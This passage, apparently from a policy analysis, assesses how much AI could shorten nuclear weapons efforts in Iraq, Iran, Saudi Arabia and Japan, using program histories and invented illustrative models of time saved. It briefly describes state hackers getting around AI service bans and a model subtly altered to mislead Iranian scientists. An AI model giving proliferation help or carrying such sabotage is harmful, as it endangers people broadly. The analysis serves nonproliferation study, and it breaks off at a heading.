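Some of Iraq's delays came from missing information. One team was making slow progress until August 1988, when German engineers began bringing it European design documents, which the Iraq Survey Group credits with moving the team's work forward. Even with this help, the team had only one machine running on a test stand by early 1991. A modern AI model could not simply replace such documents, but it might have saved the scientists some time on other tasks.

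During several of the worst delays, someone in the program already had the right answer. Obeidi knew his work needed two years. The scientists knew by 1987 that they would miss their deadline, and they hid it. According to Kampani, a proven alternative to Jafar's technical choice was available all along. Better information would not have prevented the duplicated work or the meetings spent assigning blame. Suppose Iraq lost two of its ten years to missing information and three to rivalry, fear and false reporting. If AI had halved the first delay and left the second unchanged, it would have saved one year.

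Even so, Iraq would probably have gained more from AI than Libya. It had enough trained people to use good advice and notice bad advice, and some of its coordination problems, such as teams repeating each other's work, are easier to fix than a lack of staff. AI might also have given Saddam the independent check on his scientists that he lacked. But it would have had to rely on records kept by the people who were hiding the delays, and after 1987 its findings would have reached him through Kamel, who also misled him. Managers might have rejected bad news as well. One who was told that a task would take a year, and replied that it must take 45 days, is unlikely to have accepted an AI's estimate of two years. If Saddam had punished scientists whom the AI found to be behind schedule, they would soon have learned to falsify the records too. AI could have saved Iraq several years if its managers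 had wanted accurate reports, but perhaps only one year under the managers it had.

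## Iran: an advanced program under attack

Iran has gone much further toward a nuclear weapon than Libya or Iraq ever did. By June 2025 it was running three enrichment plants, and AP (2025) reported that its most highly enriched uranium could supply as many as 10 bombs if it decided to build them. Nobody outside Iran has shown that it ever built one, and the obstacles have changed over time. Until 2003 Iran was short of skill and suppliers, and then other governments found out what it was doing. Over the next 22 years its capabilities grew, but its leaders held back from building a weapon. Since June 2025, Israel and the United States have bombed its plants, and Israel has killed many of its scientists.

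### Short of skill, then exposed

Iran's nuclear program began under the Shah with Western help. The United States supplied a research reactor in 1967, and a West German company started building a power plant at Bushehr in 1975. After the 1979 revolution, the foreign contractors left, along with many Iranian specialists, and Iraqi aircraft later bombed the unfinished plant. Russia took over construction in 1995 and needed 16 years to connect the plant to the grid.

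Iran began buying centrifuge technology from Khan's network in 1987 but told inspectors that it had not tested a centrifuge with uranium until 1999. Meanwhile, it was losing other suppliers. In 1997 China agreed, under American pressure, not to start any new nuclear projects in Iran.

The physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh led a separate weapons effort, the Amad Plan. In its final assessment of December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had coordinated this work before the end of 2003 but had not advanced beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The US National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007 judged that Iran halted its weapons work in the fall of 2003 in response to international pressure. An exiled opposition group had revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and the United States had invaded neighboring Iraq in March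 2003.

AI's help with skill would have mattered more in this period than in the other two. Iran spent twelve years learning to use what it had bought, which came with poor explanations. If good advice had saved three of those years, the opposition group might have exposed a working plant instead of a building site. But the program would still have been exposed, and it was exposure that ended the weapons work.

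### Growing means without a decision

Iran resumed enrichment in 2006 after a pause for negotiations. In 2015 it agreed with six world powers to put about two-thirds of its centrifuges in storage and give up nearly all its enriched uranium. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits a year later. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021. Iran later became the only non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accumulate uranium close to weapons grade.

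Iran's enrichment work kept growing despite sanctions, sabotage and changes of government. This fits poorly with Hymans's suggestion in 2012 that Iran's program might fail on its own, as badly managed programs often had. Hymans could still be right about weaponization, because Iran's managers have not had to show that they can finish it.

American intelligence agencies reported in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003. He may not have wanted a bomb, or he may have wanted one and feared that Israel or the United States would catch Iran before it finished. Outsiders would have seen the same behavior in both cases. AI could have changed his decision only if he was afraid of being caught, because a shorter final stage might have made the risk seem acceptable.

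Khamenei, who made that decision, has been killed. Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reports that Iran has since pledged not to build a weapon, and that IAEA head Rafael Grossi wants strict checks on the pledge.

### Breakout time and the time to a weapon

Politicians most often quote breakout time, which leaves out weaponization. American officials put it at two or three months before the 2015 agreement and at about a year while Iran complied. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that it had fallen to about 12 days. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in May 2025 that it was probably less than a week.

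A usable weapon takes much longer, and the estimates vary more. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking US officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need several months after producing the material. When Israel attacked in June 2025, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could have a weapon within a year, or even a few months. CNN reported a few days later that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was up to three years from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target.

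The estimates differ partly because they count different things. A crude device takes less work to build than a weapon that a missile can carry. The forecasters also had little evidence, since Iran had apparently stopped its organized weapons work two decades earlier.

If weaponization takes a year, the fall in breakout time from a year to a week cut the total time to a weapon from two years to just over one. Cutting that week to a day would save almost nothing. By 2025 nearly all the remaining time was in weaponization, which is also where a shortage of skilled people would have mattered most.

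Estimates of how far the June 2025 strikes set Iran back also differ because they measure different things. In a leaked first assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at a few months. In July, the Pentagon put it at one to two years. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said many years. Grossi thought Iran could restart some enrichment within months, which is a much smaller task than rebuilding everything it had lost, so his estimate is compatible with the Pentagon's. All of these estimates predate the 2026 war.

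### How things stand in December 2026

Israel attacked Iran from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States struck three sites on June 22. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working at the time. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, found "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade output at those plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

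The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. In June, AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) described a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions. But the fighting soon resumed. In late July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) described continuing American strikes and an intelligence assessment that the United States and Iran were stuck between peace and war. President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, a nuclear site that had not yet been hit, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

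The United States and Iran were still negotiating in November. Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, reported Trump's clearest sign yet that diplomacy might avert another major escalation. Twelve days later, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled over Iran's uranium stockpile. Iran's security chief said the country will not send the material abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

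Inspectors can say very little about what remains of Iran's nuclear program. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, 13 of which were not hit in the strikes of June 2025, but the IAEA inspected only one last quarter, the power plant at Bushehr. FDD (2026), an American think tank that takes a hard line on Iran, says Iran allows even that only because Russia insists. The IAEA's last estimate of the uranium stockpile is for June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began.

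The IAEA is most concerned about a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attack prevented the visit. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran's government calls normal inspections under continuing attack "irrational" and unworkable, according to Iranian state media outlet Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in a joint statement in September that no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors out (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). Iran may also be keeping them out to gain leverage, since uncertainty about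 its uranium is one of the few things it has left to bargain with. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) reports Grossi saying that Tehran now links the inspectors' return to a wider agreement.

| Subject | What is known | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | Strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three that were working in June 2025 | The location and condition of the fourth |
| Enriched uranium | Much of it probably survived the 2025 strikes | How much is left and where it is |
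| Centrifuges | Strikes disabled those installed at the three plants | How many others Iran has |
| Specialists | Israel killed at least 14 in June 2025 | How many experienced people remain |
| Intentions | Iran has pledged not to build a weapon | Whether its new leaders will keep the pledge |

The judgment that the uranium probably survived is based on the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, which also notes that Iranian officials say the country has stopped enriching. Grossi has seen no sign that Iran has tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, according to Sky News Arabia's *غروسي*. This is some evidence that a lack of working plants still holds the program back, but it covers only the places that outsiders are watching. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* found hardly any difference between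 the IAEA's reports from before and after the start of the 2026 war, which reflects the inspectors' lack of access more than the effect of the bombs.

### What the killings of scientists show

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists and engineers and wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi. An ambush in November 2020 killed Fakhrizadeh, the former head of the Amad Plan. Iran blamed Israel for all these attacks. In June 2025 Israel attacked openly and killed Abbasi. Its ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said Israel had killed at least 14 physicists and engineers.

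Enrichment grew quickly after the first killings, which suggests that Iran's progress did not depend on the knowledge of a few people. Iran roughly doubled its installed centrifuges between early 2010 and late 2013, despite tighter sanctions and the Stuxnet computer worm, which had wrecked about a thousand machines. Abbasi recovered and became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization within three months. Less than five months after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran began enriching uranium to its highest level yet.

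This shows fairly well that no small group was indispensable to enrichment, but it is little help in judging weaponization. Four people were a tiny part of a workforce of thousands, and one of them was a manager who handled purchasing. Fakhrizadeh's expertise was in weapons work, which outsiders could not measure before or after he died. The 2025 killings removed far more of the relevant people. But they happened during the same days as the bombing, and inspectors left the country soon afterward, so nobody can separate the effects of the killings from those of the bombing.

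Zarka argued that losing a whole group of scientists at once would set Iran back by quite a number of years. He was describing a loss of tacit knowledge, and the scientists' ages support his argument. A scientist who was 35 when the Amad Plan stopped would have been 57 in June 2025, so most of the people with direct experience were probably near the end of their careers, and there may not have been many of them. Iraq's experience also suggests that such skills fade when people stop using them.

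Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who specializes in nonproliferation, disagreed. He said that Iran had less qualified substitutes who would eventually get the job done, and that blueprints would survive for the next generation of doctoral students. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, likewise told Parliament that strikes could not destroy knowledge Iran had gathered over decades. Iran has kept records of its weapons work, including a large archive of Amad Plan documents that Israeli agents stole from a warehouse in Tehran in 2018. Several of the dead scientists had also spent years training others as university professors.

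The disagreement is partly about how many people shared each skill. Suppose a weapons team needs ten skills, and each specialist has an independent 50% chance of dying in an attack. The chance that at least one person survives for every skill is about 6% if two people have each skill, and about 73% if five do. Both sides could accept the same death toll and still disagree about the damage. This example treats deaths as random, but Israel chose its targets in June 2025, presumably for their importance. That makes Zarka's case stronger, at least over the next few years. Fitzpatrick's is stronger over a decade or more, because Iran could train replacements in that time if people were willing to do the work.

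Some may not be. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear forces analyst, suggested that one purpose of the killings was to scare people away from such programs. Fear can also lead a government to turn on its own scientists. In August 2025 Iran executed Rouzbeh Vadi, a nuclear scientist whom it accused of giving Israel information about a colleague who died in the June attack. Iraq's teams became less honest and cooperative under much milder threats than these.

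### Whether AI could replace the dead

An AI model could act as a kind of extra specialist. In the example with two people for each skill, if AI had an even chance of covering any skill the team lost, the chance of keeping all ten skills would rise from 6% to about 26%. The difficult question is how close AI comes to having that even chance.

Evidence from other fields suggests that AI helps with computer-based work. In a trial by Brosch and colleagues, German apprentices did much better on tasks beyond their training when they used AI, and AI models have improved since then. An Iranian physicist from a neighboring field could learn the basics of a dead colleague's subject faster with AI than from books alone. Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for beginners in a laboratory, but those beginners worked alone.

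In Iran's case, AI is worst at judging whether the work is good enough. Iran has never tested a nuclear weapon, so it has no results of its own to check an AI's advice against. The surviving veterans could catch some errors, but Iran is short of them. AI would therefore help more if Fitzpatrick is right that many capable people remain than if Zarka is right that the group is gone.

Unlike a human recruit, AI cannot be assassinated, and a program that needed fewer people would give foreign spies fewer targets. But if the team relied heavily on software, spies could target that instead. After Stuxnet, Iranian scientists have good reason to distrust foreign code, and a model subtly altered to give bad advice could mislead them for months. Checking every answer would protect them but use up much of the time that AI saved.

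Using AI to train successors looks more promising than using it to replace experts outright, but it is slower. It also does not solve recruitment, because students who can safely study with AI at home become targets once they join a weapons team.

### What AI Iran can get

Iran has capable computer scientists, and its universities publish a good deal of AI research, but it has little computing power. In August 2024 Khamenei told the cabinet that Iran had to master the deeper layers of AI, and warned that other countries might one day create an agency like the IAEA to control access to it. In March 2025 the government presented a prototype of a national AI platform, developed with Sharif University of Technology and based on open-source models.

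American sanctions bar the sale of advanced AI chips to Iran. Simorgh, a supercomputer the government opened in 2021, had a reported speed of 0.56 petaflops, or 560 trillion calculations per second. A single leading AI chip can exceed that speed on the simpler arithmetic AI uses. Iran may have acquired better machines since, but Simorgh is very small for training large models. Electricity shortages and internet shutdowns, including a nearly complete one during the June 2025 war, also make steady work harder.

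These limits matter less for using AI than for building it, since anyone can download open-weight models. Iranian users have also reached closed models whose developers do not serve the country. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that it had banned accounts linked to CyberAv3ngers, a hacking group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups used its Gemini model the most of the state-backed hackers it tracked. Neither case involved nuclear work, but both show that a determined government can get around a ban on service.

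Official reports give no sign that Iran has used AI in its nuclear program. The IAEA's June 2026 report does not mention AI, and neither does the section on Iran's nuclear program in the American intelligence agencies' March 2025 threat assessment. This is weak evidence that Iran isn't using AI, because inspectors have hardly been able to visit the program and would have nothing to count if a model ran on ordinary office computers. AI tools are so easy to get that it would be surprising if no Iranian nuclear engineer had ever used one for routine work.

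### How much time AI could save

Suppose Iran needs 12 months to make a usable weapon once it has the fissile material, skilled desk work takes up 30% of the critical path, and AI makes that work five times as fast. The duration formula then gives about 9.1 months, a saving of nearly three months. If the job takes three years, as the longer American estimate suggested, the same assumptions save almost nine months.

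Now suppose Iran first has to spend two years rebuilding plants, and only a tenth of this is desk work because most of it is construction and installing machinery. AI would save a little under two months of the rebuilding. Together with the three months saved on the weapon itself, this would cut the total from 36 months to about 31, or by 13%.

Iran could also rebuild the plants and work on the weapon at the same time. The rebuilding would then determine the schedule, and faster weapon work would not shorten it. The time saved would shrink to the two months gained on the plants. A single air raid that set construction back a year would cause a delay six times as long as that saving.

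Desk work's share of the job could grow, but at the current 30%, the 12-month job would still take 8.4 months even if AI eliminated all the desk work. Larger time savings would have to come from automating physical work, which would require robots Iran does not have, or from managing the program better.

### Mid-level capability against detection and attack

In early 2025 Iran was close to an ideal candidate for AI assistance. It had trained people, working plants and a large stock of nuclear material, so it could use advice, and it still had most of the weaponization work to do. Libya could not have used much of the help, and established nuclear powers had finished weaponization long ago. Iran fit both of Bajema and Zarka's answers about who gains most.

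One objection is that Iran has seldom stopped for technical reasons. Exposure ended the Amad Plan, its leaders then chose not to build a weapon, and in June 2025 bombing destroyed in days facilities that had taken years to build. But Iran expanded enrichment for most of the period from 2006 to 2025 despite the threat of attack, and only the 2015 agreement stopped that expansion, for a few years. Detection and attack have limited Iran when other governments were willing to act, and often they were not.

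The two claims also affect each other, because a faster program gives an enemy less time to find it. Suppose a secret effort takes 12 months, and each month there is a 10% chance that another government discovers and stops it. Its chance of finishing is 28%. If AI shortens the work to nine months, that chance rises to 39%. But the other side also has AI, and if that raises the monthly risk from 10% to 13%, the chance of finishing falls back to 29%.

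A monthly risk of 10% may be far too low for Iran. Israel could not have killed so many scientists in a few days without knowing who they were and where they lived. In early 2026 the IAEA, without any access, used commercial satellite images to spot regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored enriched uranium. At a monthly risk of 25%, Iran's chance of finishing is about 3% if the work takes 12 months and 7.5% if AI shortens it to nine. Iran would still be very likely to fail, even though AI would more than double its chance.

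A shorter final stage could also bring the next attack sooner. In June 2025 Israel struck while American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a weapon, and Netanyahu justified the attack partly by how little time might remain before Iran had one. If a government counts on a year's warning and comes to believe that AI has cut that to nine months, it has a reason to act on weaker evidence.

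Attacks can also increase the desire for a bomb, as the raid on Osirak apparently did in Iraq. The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reports that Western officials now consider a secret Iranian weapons effort more likely than before the first strikes. This account is secondhand, and the officials cannot inspect the sites, but the reasoning is plausible because Iran's leaders have already suffered much of the punishment that building a bomb might have brought, without having one.

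While Iran's plants are in ruins and its enemies keep watching and striking, AI would probably save it a few months at most. AI would matter more if the attacks stopped and the inspectors did not return. Iran could then rebuild, and its pace would again depend on how many skilled people it had and what its leaders wanted. If Iran instead agreed to dilute its uranium and let inspectors back in, it would need much longer to make a weapon, and more of the work would depend on plants that AI cannot build.

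## Saudi Arabia: money and AI investment without a nuclear workforce

Saudi Arabia has no known nuclear weapons program. It promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1988, and the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) finds no evidence that it has broken its obligations. But its leaders have said they would get a nuclear weapon if Iran did, and they are spending heavily on AI. Saudi Arabia has money and a working government but very few nuclear specialists, so it may be the clearest case of a state where a lack of skill is the main obstacle to building one.

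### What Saudi Arabia has and lacks

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs besides the will to build a bomb. Saudi Arabia already has several items on the list, including money, computing power and organizations that can manage large construction projects. It has no means of producing fissile material and few of the specialists who would work with it. Delivery is a smaller problem, because the country has bought Chinese ballistic missiles that could technically carry a nuclear warhead.

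Saudi Arabia's civilian nuclear sector consists mostly of plans. An Argentine company has finished building a research reactor, but the reactor has no fuel, so nobody can learn by running it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026), the government approved a nuclear energy program in 2017, created a regulator in 2018 and set up a company to run future plants in 2022. The government also invited technical bids for two large power reactors in 2022 and has extended the bidding several times.

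Little public data exists on the size of Saudi Arabia's nuclear workforce. King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah has taught nuclear engineering since the 1970s, and a few dozen Saudi engineers trained in South Korea after the two countries agreed in 2015 to develop a small reactor together. But Saudi Arabia has never had a power reactor for them to work on. Government scholarships have sent well over 100,000 Saudis to foreign universities, so the country has many engineers and scientists it could retrain, which Libya, an earlier rich newcomer to nuclear work, never had.

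Saudi Arabia's record in managing large projects is mixed. Its national oil company, Aramco, is the best sign that it could build a capable nuclear organization. American companies started the business in 1933, the government bought them out in stages between 1973 and 1980, and its first Saudi president took over in 1984. Saudis learned the industry over half a century by working in it beside experienced foreigners. Neom, the desert megacity that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has championed, is less encouraging. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that an internal audit had found evidence that some managers had deliberately manipulated its finances. A secret weapons project run like Neom could suffer from the kind of false reporting that hurt Iraq's program, and poor management would then limit it more than a lack of skill.

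### Threats to match Iran

The crown prince told CBS in March 2018 that his country did not want a bomb but would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed one. Adel al-Jubeir, then foreign minister, repeated the threat that June. Foreign Minister Prince Faisal bin Farhan said in 2022 that "all bets are off" if Iran got a working weapon.

These statements may have been meant partly for Washington, since a state that threatens to build a bomb can ask for security guarantees in return for not doing so. They are also conditional, and the condition seems further from being met now that Iran's known enrichment plants are in ruins. Saudi Arabia may also be able to rely on an ally's weapons, which would require no nuclear workforce of its own. In September 2025 it signed a mutual defense pact with Pakistan, whose defense minister suggested that Pakistan's nuclear arsenal would protect the kingdom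 and then backed away from the idea.

### The agreement with the United States

American and Saudi ministers signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) calls the legal foundation for a multibillion-dollar partnership. The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reported on December 2 that the Senate would vote within days on a resolution to block the agreement, but that the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers. The next day, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) said the agreement would probably come into force later in December. Democrats take control of Congress in January and could still make the agreement hard to carry out.

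Enrichment is the most contested part of the U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal. President Trump wrote on July 23 that there would be none, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal*. But the agreement provides for a two-year joint study, after which the two governments could agree in writing to allow enrichment for reactor fuel. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) describes one possibility, an American-built and American-run plant that would not give Saudi Arabia access to the technology. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia can pursue it alone or with another country after ten years. Trump has added that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia recognizing Israel, though the text contains no such condition.

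Inspections in Saudi Arabia will be weaker than those the United States used to demand. The country has had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 2009, but until 2024 a protocol for countries with little nuclear material suspended most of the agreement's procedures. Saudi Arabia has refused the Additional Protocol, a wider agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared work. The new deal with the United States uses a bilateral arrangement instead. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because it strengthens monitoring only at sites where the two countries work together and does not guarantee access anywhere else.

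Supporters of the deal argue that Russia or China would otherwise help Saudi Arabia with fewer conditions. The Arms Control Association replies that neither has supplied enrichment technology so far, although both already cooperate with the kingdom. Competition among suppliers may still have influenced Washington, which eventually dropped its demand that the kingdom give up enrichment after Saudi Arabia held out for more than a decade. Sukin and Mukherjee note in *Navigating the New Nuclear Map* that US-Chinese rivalry affects the Middle Eastern nuclear energy market and its proliferation risks.

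### What the AI money buys

In May 2025 the crown prince launched Humain, an AI company owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia agreed to supply it with 18,000 advanced chips as the first part of an order for several hundred thousand over five years, and the chipmaker AMD announced a $10 billion joint project with it. Humain said it aimed for 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030. In November 2025 the US government allowed Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips, subject to security and reporting rules. That month Humain also announced a 500-megawatt data center with Elon Musk's company xAI, in which it invested $3 billion in February 2026. Many of these figures are targets, and some of the data centers may never open.

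Despite its size, this investment would add little to a nuclear program. Running a downloaded model for a few hundred engineers needs only a tiny fraction of Humain's planned capacity. The large data centers would matter more for training a specialized model, but Saudi Arabia has no weapons data to train it on and few people who could judge its answers.

Saudi Arabia's AI spending could even make a bomb less attractive. Humain depends on American chips, and Washington could stop licensing them if it caught Saudi Arabia starting a weapons program. The crown prince would be risking one of his largest investments, whereas North Korea had little to lose by defying other countries.

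Data centers strengthen the civilian case for reactors. Senator Edward Markey, who opposes the agreement, says the kingdom does not need nuclear power because it has oil, gas, wind and sunshine. At full load, 1.9 gigawatts of data centers would use about two-thirds of the output of the two planned reactors. That demand weakens his objection, although gas and solar plants could also meet it.

### How the Emirates built a workforce

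The United Arab Emirates shows how long a rich, well-run newcomer can take to build a nuclear workforce, even with foreign partners. In December 2009 it hired a South Korean consortium to build four power reactors at Barakah. The first started up in August 2020, nearly 11 years later, and the fourth entered commercial service in September 2024. The state nuclear company grew to between 2,000 and 3,000 employees, about 60% of them Emirati by its own count.

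The plant's first reactor was originally due to start in 2017. In May 2018, with construction essentially finished, the company said it would not load fuel until the end of 2019 or early 2020, because the operators needed more time to finish their preparations and obtain approvals. Builders also had to repair gaps in the concrete of some containment buildings, so staffing may not account for the whole delay. Even so, the delay is unusually direct evidence that a lack of skilled staff can hold back a nuclear project with plenty of money and equipment.

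After its fourth reactor opened, the UAE still relied on foreign training and staff, and its training programs had not yet produced fully capable Emirati leaders, according to the Energy for Growth Hub's *The UAE is a successful non proliferation model for nuclear newcomers* (2025).

A weapons program would need different people. The Emiratis learned from suppliers how to run plants that someone else had designed and built. Nobody openly teaches weaponization, so training a weapons team may take longer than training the Emirati reactor staff did. It could also take less time, since a weapons team can be smaller than the staff of four power reactors and does not have to satisfy a civilian regulator.

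### How much of the learning AI could shorten

Baxter argues in *Nuclear Communities* that the structure of a country's technical community affects whether it gets a nuclear weapon and how long it takes. The features he examines include the community's size, how closely its members are connected and how far secrecy divides them. Baxter's *Tacit Knowledge Networks and Nuclear Energy Aspirants* (2026) covers countries that want nuclear energy, with case studies from Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

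If Baxter is right about structure, giving every engineer an AI model would solve only part of the problem. In an established community, an engineer with a strange result knows who saw something similar ten years ago. A new Saudi workforce would have few people with that experience, and an AI model cannot pass on what nobody has recorded. It could help a small group keep better records and find one another's work, but secrecy would restrict this.

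AI could shorten study more easily than the other parts of training. Suppose a specialist needs four years of study and four of supervised work. If AI halved the study and cut the supervised work by a tenth, training would take 5.6 years instead of eight, or 30% less time. The trials of AI at work and in the laboratory suggest that it would shorten study more than supervised work, though halving the study time may be too optimistic if students let AI do the work for them.

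Supervised work requires an operating plant and an experienced supervisor. Saudi Arabia could get both through civilian cooperation, as the Emirates did. But its foreign partners would then see much of what its engineers were learning, and they would probably leave if the kingdom turned to weapons. AI would be most valuable to Saudi Arabia once they left, but how much of their teaching it could replace would depend on how far Saudi engineers had progressed.

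### Large relative gains from a very low start

Saudi Arabia is a strong candidate for the largest relative gain from AI. It has money, many graduates and at least one organization, Aramco, that shows it can absorb a foreign industry, so it could use much of the help it received. The earlier model of success, with new invented figures, illustrates this for a newcomer whose skill AI doubles.

| Invented case | Materials | Skill | Management | Chance of success |
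|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4% |
| Newcomer with AI | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.8% |
| Newcomer with an enrichment plant | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 11.2% |
| Newcomer with both | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 22.4% |

AI doubles the newcomer's chance in both situations, a far larger relative gain than the strong state's in the earlier example. But doubling the chance adds only 1.4 percentage points without an enrichment plant, compared with 11.2 with one. On these numbers, the main limit is materials rather than skill, and a decision by Saudi Arabia's suppliers matters far more than access to AI.

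The wait for fissile material can also limit how much time AI saves. Suppose Saudi Arabia needs 11 years to build a workforce, as the Emirates did before their first reactor started, and has to wait ten years for its own source of fissile material. If AI cuts the workforce time by 30%, the workforce is ready in under eight years, but the program still takes ten, so it saves one year instead of more than three. The saving would be larger if Saudi Arabia designed and built the enrichment plant itself, because the plant's schedule would then also depend on skilled people.

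An American-run plant might be ready sooner, but Saudi Arabia would have to seize it or divert material while Americans were running it. A secret Saudi plant would be harder to find without the Additional Protocol, but it would still need equipment from abroad, and Saudi Arabia's repeated threats give intelligence agencies a reason to watch its purchases. Any plant would also be within range of Saudi Arabia's enemies. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of more than 1,200 attacks on the country by Iran and groups it backs between February and May 2026.

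A shortage of experienced people could still become the main constraint later. If Saudi Arabia obtained enrichment in the 2030s and inspectors' access remained limited, that shortage would be one of the last obstacles. AI will probably be much better by then, but the kingdom would also have had a decade to train people in the ordinary way.

The agreement may matter sooner in the Emirates, which already have working reactors and trained staff. Their own 2009 agreement lets the United States end cooperation if they enrich uranium. It also entitles them to ask for talks on changing the terms if another Middle Eastern country gets a better deal.

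## Japan and South Korea: the means without the decision

Japan and South Korea have most of what Saudi Arabia lacks. Both run large civilian nuclear industries, train their own engineers and export complicated machinery. They are the usual examples of latent nuclear states, and if AI helps capable countries most, they should be among those that gain most. But Japan has had no known weapons program since the Second World War, and South Korea gave up its only one in the 1970s. Both have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build a bomb.

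### How scholars measure latency

Almost everyone counts Japan as a latent nuclear state, but estimates of how many others there are vary widely. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) cites earlier counts that range from 34 to 69 countries. In 2005, Greenpeace stated that 35 to 40 countries could build nuclear weapons within several months, a claim the political scientist Scott Sagan calls clearly misleading.

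Much of the confusion about which countries could build nuclear weapons comes from scoring them on general indicators such as steel production, electricity supply and numbers of engineers, as older datasets did. One of these datasets gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela its highest score for 2001, although none of the four could make fissile material.

Fuhrmann and Tkach looked instead for plants that enrich uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel, which means extracting its plutonium. They searched the public record on all 69 countries that had built a research reactor, and required at least two independent sources for each plant. They found 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Ten of those countries acquired nuclear weapons. (Bleek's list of countries that explored a weapons program also has 31 names, but that is a coincidence.)

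Their threshold is low, since a single laboratory puts a country on the list. Algeria and Romania each had one facility. They also discuss a stricter measure, which counts only countries without nuclear weapons that can make nuclear fuel in large plants. Only Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands meet it.

Japan is on both lists. South Korea is only on the longer one, because of past laboratory work, even though its nuclear industry is far larger than Brazil's or Argentina's. A count of plants shows how much slow physical work a country has already done, but it is a poor guide to how well the country could use outside help. South Korea would rank near the top by that measure.

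### Japan's plutonium and plants

Japan owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024, enough in principle for thousands of weapons. Less than nine tonnes of it were in Japan, and the rest was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract. Japan meant to use the plutonium as reactor fuel, but the stock has shrunk slowly because most of its ordinary reactors shut down after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and in 2016 it abandoned its main experimental reactor designed to run on plutonium fuel.

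Japan also has a working enrichment plant at Rokkasho, in the north, and is building a large reprocessing plant beside it. No other country without nuclear weapons has a reprocessing project on this scale. The United States gave long-term consent to Japanese reprocessing in a 1988 agreement.

The reprocessing plant shows that even a rich industrial country can't always build what it wants on schedule. Construction began in 1993, and the owner planned to finish in 1997. It has since postponed completion more than two dozen times, and in August 2024 it set a new target of March 2027. Technical faults caused some of the delays, and stricter safety rules after Fukushima caused others. A weapons program could ignore the safety regulator but would still have to fix the technical faults.

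Japanese governments have considered the bomb and rejected it. In the late 1960s the government secretly commissioned experts to study the question, and they concluded that Japan could build a few weapons, but that doing so would isolate it and make it less safe. Since 1967 the country has followed three "non-nuclear principles", under which it will not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them onto its territory. In December 2025 an unnamed official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have its own nuclear weapons. The government replied that its policy had not changed.

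### South Korea's abandoned program

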